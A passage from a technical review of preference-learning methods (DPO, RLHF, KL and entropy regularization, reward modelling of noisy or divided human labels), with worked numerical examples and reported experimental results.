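| Reference, θ = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, first and third compared | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, first and second compared | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse than the reference in the second row, even though the annotators follow the assumed model exactly. RLHF avoids this if its reward model is accurate, because it adjusts θ according to the rewards of all three answers. The result is similar if the data include a few comparisons of the other pairs. But a language model is much more flexible than a policy with one parameter, so the example doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

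Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward during training. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that would not, to a first approximation, change the policy RLHF would produce. In the example, these numbers can account for the first two answers being better on average than the third, so θ only has to account for the difference between the first two. As long as the data include some comparisons of every pair, θ settles at −0.5, as in the third row, regardless of how common each pair is. The result matches RLHF only approximately, but the match improves as β grows.

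On the exam questions, AuxDPO raised accuracy from the original model's 25.4% to 39.3%, while DPO raised it to 27.1%. When Gopalan and colleagues trained the model on some of the exam questions and tested it on the rest, AuxDPO scored 52.0% and DPO 46.6%. These gains are large, but AuxDPO's extra numbers could also help by absorbing noisy or unusual labels, and the comparison with DPO doesn't separate that benefit from the one the theory predicts.

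### When the reference prefers the losing answer

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the best RLHF policy gives the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. That condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose it does so by 100 to 1, people choose the preferred response 55% of the time, and β = 0.1. The reward difference is 0.2, which multiplies the preferred response's odds by 7.39, but the best RLHF policy still favours the rejected response by about 14 to 1.

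Yang and colleagues say that DPO pursues a different goal in such cases, because its loss keeps falling as the winner gains probability. However, their proof assumes that the winner wins every time. With labels in the 55–45 proportion that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, DPO's loss is lowest at the same 14-to-1 policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the algebra of the derivation holds whichever response the best policy favours. Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and RLHF have the same solution whenever the fitted rewards are finite, even if people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. DPO and RLHF therefore disagree here mostly because of the same problem with unanimous labels.

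The example shows that a low DPO loss doesn't mean the model assigns higher probability to the responses people prefer. Yang and colleagues estimate that their condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with an instruction-tuned Llama model and β = 0.1. But the condition can fail just because people preferred the longer answer. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response usually has a much lower probability than a short one.

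RLHF allows the policy to prefer the losing response when the KL penalty outweighs the reward. Constrained preference optimization (CPO) changes this objective by adding a bonus for favouring the winning response. In the DPO loss, this bonus becomes a margin by which the winner's implicit reward has to exceed the loser's.

| Test | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 25.1% | 26.6% |
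| Arena-Hard | 28.9% | 32.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, reference trained on some rejected answers | 17.2% | 27.6% |

The first two rows show modest gains in win rate. In the last row, Yang and colleagues made the reference policy worse by training it on the rejected answers from a fifth of the data, and CPO helped much more. They also tried a simpler correction, which ignores the reference policy's preference whenever it favours the rejected answer. This scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with a newer judge, against 34.0% for CPO, so removing the reference policy's wrong preferences doesn't fully explain CPO's advantage.

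### What people compare in sequential tasks

An annotator who helps train a robot usually compares two short clips of its behaviour. Early methods assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju et al., 2025) explains why this often fails. If the robot earns a reward only when it finishes a task, a clip of it approaching the goal and a clip of it wandering away both have a total reward of zero. Under the assumption, people would choose between them at random, but most would prefer the first.

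Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, assumes that people compare how good each action is relative to optimal behaviour. With an entropy bonus, this advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q and V are the soft values of the best policy. By the soft Bellman equation, it equals α log π(a|s). The probability that people prefer clip 1 to clip 2 is therefore

σ(α Σ₁ log π(a|s) − α Σ₂ log π(a|s))

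where each sum runs over the actions in one clip. As in DPO, the reward has dropped out, so the developer can train the policy directly. The method also gives less weight to the actions in the losing clip, because many policies can fit the same comparisons and some of them favour actions that appear nowhere in the data.

The formula makes the strong assumption that annotators know which actions are best in the long run and include the learner's entropy bonus in that judgment. At the fork from the first section, for example, it predicts that annotators will prefer, two times in three, a clip of the robot going to the room with two identical exits, even though the extra exit adds no reward.

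The claim becomes stranger for longer clips. Suppose one robot takes ten steps across open ground, with three equally good actions at each step, and another takes ten steps along a path with only one sensible action at each. Both behave perfectly, but each step has a soft advantage of −α log 3 on open ground and about zero on the path. Even with α = 0.1, the formula predicts that people prefer the clip of the path 75% of the time. If the advantage were computed from ordinary values, without an entropy bonus, both clips would score zero.

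Cho and colleagues object to a different part of the model. An optimal advantage assumes that the robot will act optimally after each action, whoever produced the clip. They propose regret instead:

regret(s,a) = V(s) − Qᵖ(s,a)

V is still the soft value under the best policy, but Qᵖ is the soft value of taking the action and then continuing with the policy p that produced the clip. Suppose a robot picks up a cup correctly, but its policy always drops the cup a moment later. Picking up the cup has a good advantage but high regret. Cho and colleagues therefore label each clip with the policy that produced it, so that the learner doesn't attribute the results of a bad policy to chance in the environment.

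This helps when the data come from robots of different abilities, and Cho and colleagues report better results in simulated robot tasks. But for regret to describe how people form preferences, annotators must anticipate what the robot would do after the clip ends. An annotator who sees only the cup being picked up cannot know that it will fall. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that "it is unclear how humans evaluate their preferences".

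Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse annotators who compare two actions in the same state. Their theorem assumes that people follow the softmax rule, with temperature τ, over the soft-optimal values Q. The learner treats the difference in its own log probabilities, multiplied by a constant c, as the difference that determines people's choices. The policy that fits best is then proportional to exp(Q/(cτ)), which is also the best policy for an agent with an entropy coefficient of

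α = cτ

The learner's entropy bonus depends partly on how inconsistent the annotators are. If c is 0.5 and τ is 1, the policy's entropy coefficient is 0.5, and if the annotators are twice as noisy, it is 1. The theorem also requires Q to include an entropy bonus with the same coefficient. If the developer changes c, the annotators would have to value the actions differently for the theorem to hold, although they have no reason to know c.

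Khorasani and colleagues note that their algorithm can run without this assumption, and they don't test it on people. In a grid world, they simulated annotators who compared the total rewards of whole paths, and used the majority vote of 500 annotators as the label. If each annotator prefers the better path 55% of the time, the majority does so about 99% of the time, so the vote removes most of the noise that becomes an entropy bonus in the theorem. Researchers could test soft-optimal preferences more directly by asking people to compare equally successful clips that differ only in how many other good actions were available.

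## What happens to inferred values when the reasons are combined

All the methods covered so far use the exponential formula with some temperature, but the temperature has a different meaning in each.

| Method | Reason its authors gave | Reason the evidence supports | What the temperature stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | the observer's ignorance, and imperfect behaviour | ignorance, since the tests measured forecasts | spread that the known averages leave open |
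| Reward models fitted to comparisons | labellers' errors | errors mixed with differences in taste | all the inconsistency in the labels |
| Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic | exploration, varied solutions, reusable skills | robustness and steadier training, with weaker evidence for exploration | how much reward the designer will trade for randomness |
| Entropy bonus for reasoning models | exploration | exploration, mainly among plausible tokens | the same trade, made at every token |
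| KL penalty in RLHF | closeness to a trusted model, and variety | closeness, unless β is too small | how much reward justifies leaving the reference |
| DPO | accurate rewards and variety | mathematical convenience | the KL coefficient divided by the choice temperature |

Some of these temperatures describe people, and others are settings that a designer picks. For example, Pitis treats using soft values as a design decision about whether an agent should value its own ability to choose. Problems arise when a number with one meaning is used in a formula that gives it another. Developers routinely do this in RLHF when they fit a reward using τ and then optimize it using β. An observer can make a similar mistake by applying a formula for one kind of agent to another kind. The calculation still gives an answer, but the inferred values are wrong.

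### Noisy labels weaken training

Suppose labellers follow the softmax rule with choice temperature τ, and a developer fits a reward model that fixes τ at 1. The fitted reward is then r/τ instead of r, and the best policy under the KL penalty is

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(r(a)/(τβ))

The policy behaves as if the KL coefficient on the true rewards were τβ.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example. Doubling the temperature has the same effect on labels as halving every difference in reward, so labellers who get a pair right 90% of the time at τ = 1 get it right only 75% of the time at τ = 2. The fitted difference falls from 2.20 to 1.10. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, the trained model gives the better response 98.8% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. The better response is just as good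 in both cases, but the reward model treats the labellers' more frequent mistakes as a weaker preference for it.

If all the labels are equally noisy, the developer can correct for the noise by halving β. Uneven noise is a bigger problem because it changes the relative weights of different qualities in the reward model. Suppose accuracy is worth 2 to people and a polished style is worth 1. Accuracy is hard to check, so labellers judge it with a temperature of 4, while they judge style with a temperature of 1. If each comparison varies only one quality and the reward model adds the two up, it gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and style a weight of 1. It then scores a polished but inaccurate answer 0.5 higher than a plain accurate one, although the polished answer is worth 1 less to people. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the trained model gives the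 worse answer 99.3% of the time. Changing β doesn't fix this, because the reward model ranks the answers in the wrong order.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies the assumed temperature between comparisons. A language model estimates how likely it is that a labeller's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and reward training uses a higher temperature for choices that are more likely to be biased. Suppose three in four labels favour a biased answer. Ordinary training gives that answer a reward 1.10 higher than the unbiased one. If the rationality coefficient, 1/τ, is 0.1 for the biased choices and 0.9 for the others, the best fit gives the unbiased answer a reward 1.68 higher than the biased one.

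The researchers tested the method on simulated labels, most of which favoured the biased answer. Models trained this way chose biased answers less often and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The method depends on a judge that can already recognize the bias. For some kinds of bias the judge tended to point in the wrong direction, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to detect and reverse this. Like the other methods for separating values from errors, the correction therefore relies on outside information about which answers are right.

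### Disagreement becomes error

Suppose 70% of labels rank answer A above answer B. The fitted reward difference is log(70/30), or 0.85. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the trained model's odds of giving A are (70/30)^(1/β), so it gives A 70% of the time at β = 1, 84% at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1.

Whether that is good depends on why the labels were split. If everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels are mistakes, the model should always give A. If 70% of people want A and 30% want B, what the model should do depends on its purpose. The table shows how often users get the answer they want when each asks once and the model doesn't know which group they belong to.

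| Source of the 70–30 split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips by people who all want A | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| Two groups who want different answers | 58% | 64% | 70% |
| Indifference between the answers | no difference | no difference | no difference |

Even with two groups, always giving A satisfies the most people if they all care equally. Matching the 70–30 split satisfies fewer, because it sometimes gives B to people who want A. But if someone asks the model what people think, or wants several ideas, always giving A misrepresents the population. In both cases, it is better to find out what the user wants or to give both answers in one response.

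If people are indifferent, something trivial, such as which answer appeared first on the screen, must have produced the split. Both answers are then equally good, but at β = 0.1 the model almost stops giving B, with no benefit. At β = 0.01, even a 51–49 split leads the model to give the favoured answer 98% of the time.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say that developers typically use values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raise the ratios between people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. They imagine a survey about reducing income inequality in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With β = 0.1 and a reference that gives all four options equal probability, the formula gives the minimum wage option a probability above 99.99%. GX-Chen and colleagues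 found the same amplification when they studied why trained models lose variety.

### What labellers disagree about

Many developers treat disagreement as error before they fit the reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that prominent systems keep only the majority's choice when several people label a pair. With three labellers drawn from a population split 70–30, the majority favours A 78% of the time. At β = 0.5, a model trained on these majority choices gives A 93% of the time, compared with 84% if it were trained on the individual labels.

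Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets that kept the individual labels. They found conflicting preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where every labeller saw a tie or had only a slight preference. In samples of these conflicting pairs, the most common cause they found was response length, which affected about four in ten. Other causes were formatting, taste in creative writing, and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than labellers' errors.

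This is good evidence that labels contain more than random slips, but it probably overstates how much disagreement reflects stable tastes. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask labellers to judge the same pair again. A labeller who generally likes short answers may still choose carelessly between a short and a long one. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% in another dataset and say much of it is thought to be random noise. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also cites a rate of 37%, but as an example of how preferences differ between people. The rate is compatible with both interpretations.

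Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models score one answer well above the other even when people disagree, by almost as wide a margin as when they agree. This happened even when the researchers trained the models on every individual label instead of the majority's choice, so keeping those labels isn't enough to solve the problem.

Fitting one reward to many people can also favor the option that is worse on average. Suppose 70% of people value A more than B by 1, and the other 30% value B more than A by 5. If everyone follows the softmax rule with τ = 1, A wins 51.4% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.05 higher. But B is better by 0.8 on average, because the people who prefer it care much more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the pooled labels don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, although each person's labels do, because the pool is a mixture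 of different people's models.

### Exploration becomes indifference

The same arithmetic applies when people choose a worse option to learn about it. Suppose someone would take the worse of two routes 10% of the time if they wanted only the best result today, but takes it 25% of the time because they also want to learn more about it. An observer who assumes τ = 1 infers that the routes differ in value by 1.10 instead of 2.20, and concludes that the person cares half as much about the choice as they do.

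As with the household robot, an inferred value that is too small matters when a system weighs it against a downside. The observer can't fix this by averaging over a longer period. If the person explores for half the record and then stops, they take the worse route 17.5% of the time overall, which implies a difference of 1.55. This understates their preference and doesn't describe their behaviour in either period.

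Exploration can also reverse the inferred ranking when people seek out the option they know less about, as they did in the Horizon Task. Suppose a diner expects a familiar restaurant to be better than a new one by 1, but thinks learning about the new one is worth 1.5. With τ = 1, the diner goes to the new restaurant 62% of the time. Without dated records, the observer can't tell this curiosity from liking the food, and infers that the new restaurant is better by 0.5.

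### Habit becomes value

An agent trained with a KL penalty partly follows its reference policy. We can write its best policy as

π(a) ∝ exp((r(a) + β log ρ(a))/β)

This is an ordinary softmax policy with temperature β and reward r(a) + β log ρ(a), where ρ is the reference policy. An observer who knows the temperature but assumes a plain entropy bonus therefore infers this sum instead of the true reward r(a), and overestimates the value of actions the agent took often before training.

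Suppose a language model began 99% of its answers with a greeting before RLHF, and the reward didn't depend on greetings. The trained model still uses a greeting 99% of the time. With β = 0.1, the observer concludes that greetings are worth 0.46. An observer who assumed a temperature of 1 would conclude that they are worth 4.6.

The error can be much larger when answers differ in length, because every extra token lowers the answer's probability. If each token lowers the log probability by about 1, then at β = 0.1 the inferred value of an answer that is 100 tokens longer is 10 lower, even if people like both answers equally.

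For a language model, the solution is to compare the trained model with its reference. The log-ratio β log(π/ρ) from the derivation of DPO removes the reference's tendencies if training reached the best policy. Raheja and Pochhi note that the log-ratio is undefined for responses the reference never gives and unreliable for those it gives very rarely. An outside observer may also lack access to the reference model.

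People don't come with a reference model. Someone who buys the same brand nine times in ten might like it better by 2.20, or might have a 90% habit and no preference. Watching the person in an unfamiliar place, where neither brand is a habit, could help tell which. The split should move towards even if habit explains the purchases, and stay about the same if liking does.

The reference policy sometimes contains things the designer values. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep text coherent, because their reward measured only style. In that case, r + β log ρ is a better description of what they wanted than r alone, though it also includes habits nobody chose.

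### Adding an entropy bonus that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues set out to make a model's answers match the split in people's preferences. They looked for a function R(π(a)) that, when added to the reward, makes the best policy proportional to exp(r(a)). At the best policy, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every answer. Since r must also equal log π plus a constant, this requires

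R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of πR(π), so integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the policy. The average of −log π is entropy, so the only suitable regularizer of this kind is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. The bonus makes the model reproduce everything in the labels, including any mistakes.

A KL penalty generally can't make a model match the proportions of people's preferences, even with β = 1, because the model also reproduces the reference policy's preferences. If people prefer A to B by 70 to 30 but the reference gives B 90% of the time, the trained model gives A only 21% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference almost never gives one of the answers, so the trained model almost never gives it either, even though some people prefer it. They prove that replacing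 KL with other divergences from the same general family does not remove this bias.

They drew two responses to each prompt from the reference versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared their probabilities. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. They suggest that differences in length may be the cause. If so, much of what they measured isn't a bias towards majority opinions, since a long and a short response can express the same view.

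Their entropy bonus failed when they applied it to all possible text. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable each token is on average, rose to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty, and the Llama model sometimes repeated one word over and over. This probably happened because a plain bonus spreads probability over nonsense, as it also does in reasoning models.

Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the bonus to responses whose reference probability is above a threshold and kept a KL penalty for the rest. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B with β = 1. Mismatch is the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's preferences within pairs of responses.

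| Training | Mismatch | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Restricted bonus, threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Restricted bonus, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Restricted bonus, threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

The restricted bonus reduced the mismatch with the reward model's relative preferences by up to 29%, and by 41% in the best comparison for OPT-1.3B. But responses became more than twice as long, and entropy fell, although an entropy bonus would be expected to raise it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that training concentrated the model on responses above the threshold. The mismatch measure compares the model with the reward model rather than with people, so it can't detect errors in the reward.

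### Separate coefficients for entropy and closeness

Slocum and colleagues instead use one coefficient for entropy and another for closeness to the reference. Their objective is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus α to the usual KL penalty β, which gives the policy from the first section:

π(a) ∝ ρ(a)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(a)/(α+β))

Raising α reduces the amplification of majority preferences, but it also weakens the reference policy's influence. The table shows both effects for the 70–30 split. The last column compares two answers that have equal rewards, but the reference policy gives one a million times more often than the other.

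| Coefficients | Majority answer, even reference | Majority answer, reference 9 to 1 against it | Odds of the rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, α = 0 | 70% | 21% | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| β = 0.1, α = 0 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| β = 0.1, α = 0.1 | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1 to 1,000 |
| β = 0.1, α = 0.9 | 70% | 65% | 1 to 4 |

The settings in the last row nearly match people's preferences whatever the reference favours, but they give little protection against strange text. If a reward model mistakenly scores a nonsensical answer as highly as a good one, a model with these settings gives the nonsensical answer a fifth of the time when choosing between the two. Nonsensical answers also vastly outnumber good ones. This explains why Slocum and colleagues got the best results with values of α between those that give standard training and those that match preferences exactly.

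They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model using a version of the method that, like DPO, needs no separate reward model. They set β = 0.1 and compared the result with a DPO model, raising that model's per-token temperature to increase variety. Their method gave a better trade-off on all nine pairs of quality and variety measures, and on six of them it also beat three more careful ways of sampling tokens. Raising the per-token temperature adds a chance of a bad token at every step, while the extra entropy bonus flattens the distribution over whole answers without changing their order of probability. In a short story, DPO kept giving the doctor the same name, while their method varied the name without filling the text with invented words.

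They also gave models up to 128 attempts at mathematics problems. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely approach helps. On the hard problems from a set of school mathematics questions, the new method beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. Its confidence was also a better guide to its accuracy on two multiple-choice tests.

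These are real gains, but they concern variety, repeated attempts and factual confidence, and they don't show that the models represent people's views in the right proportions. The mathematics result depends on having someone who can pick out a correct answer among the attempts. With a single attempt, the more varied models did worse.

A designer can choose a regularizer to suit the problem. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) lists entropy for exploration, mixtures of KL divergences for diversity, and the chi-squared divergence against overoptimization. It also proves that, in its model of preferences, every strongly convex regularizer allows the fast learning that earlier theory established for KL. A designer who wants only that guarantee therefore has no particular reason to choose KL.

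### Finding out why people disagree

None of these penalties can distinguish slips from differences between groups, because the labels for one pair look the same in both cases. To separate the two, developers need more information from each person. Repeated comparisons, like the repeated games in the slot-machine experiments, would show how often people contradict themselves.

Halpern and colleagues explain that collecting more than one comparison per person can also reveal groups with different tastes. With one comparison per person, a population of indifferent people looks the same as one evenly divided between strong opposing views. Under some assumptions about how tastes vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that seems to contradict this, that only rankings of three or more responses can identify types of annotator.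 The results are compatible if that theorem covers comparisons that developers can't link to one another. Developers would therefore have to record which labels came from the same person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* notes that users can't be sorted into groups when they are unlabelled and each gives as little as one comparison.

Developers who can identify the groups still have to decide how to weigh them. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a rule multiplying people's utilities favours the first answer. Richer data let developers apply either rule but don't show which is right.

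Zhang and colleagues propose a less demanding method, a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. It is trained on every label, so it learns how much people's opinions vary. It distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use it to find prompts where the language model should ask what the user wants. It doesn't identify who holds which view, and a wide range could still reflect careless labelling.

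Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy without fitting a reward. The policy's responses should win at least half their comparisons against those of any other policy. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a policy can mix several answers when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But if one answer beats every other, the unregularized method always gives that answer. With a 70–30 split between two answers, it always gives the majority's choice, as unregularized RLHF does.

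### Does it matter what β means?

Developers can reasonably reply to much of this that they may not need to know what β stands for, because they choose it by trying several values and keeping the one that produces the best model. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β can correct a reward model that is too confident or not confident enough. For instance, if every label has a temperature of 2, a developer who tunes β will settle on half the usual value without measuring τ. The calibration in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* would then be unnecessary for training.

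A single value of β works when the mismatch is the same everywhere. But suppose 70% of labels favour one answer to a chemistry question because the rest are mistakes, and 70% favour one answer to a political question because people disagree. The reward differences are identical, so if the reference policy gives both answers to each question equal probability, the trained model treats the two questions alike at any β. At β = 0.1, it is appropriately confident about chemistry but presents only one side of the political question. At β = 1, it represents both political views but gives the wrong chemistry answer 30% of the time.

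The test used to tune β can also build in an assumption about disagreement. Developers often compare models by asking which response people prefer. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer another. A model that always gives the majority answer will win 56% of comparisons against a model that gives both answers in those proportions, counting identical answers as half a win. A developer who tunes β this way will therefore favour the model that ignores the minority. Automated judges can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree, and penalize models that ask users to clarify an ambiguous request.

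Tuning β also doesn't correct the fitted reward as a measure of what people value. A β chosen for good answers can compensate for rewards that are half their true size, but it doesn't change those rewards. The error therefore returns if another developer reuses the reward model to decide whether a benefit outweighs its drawbacks.
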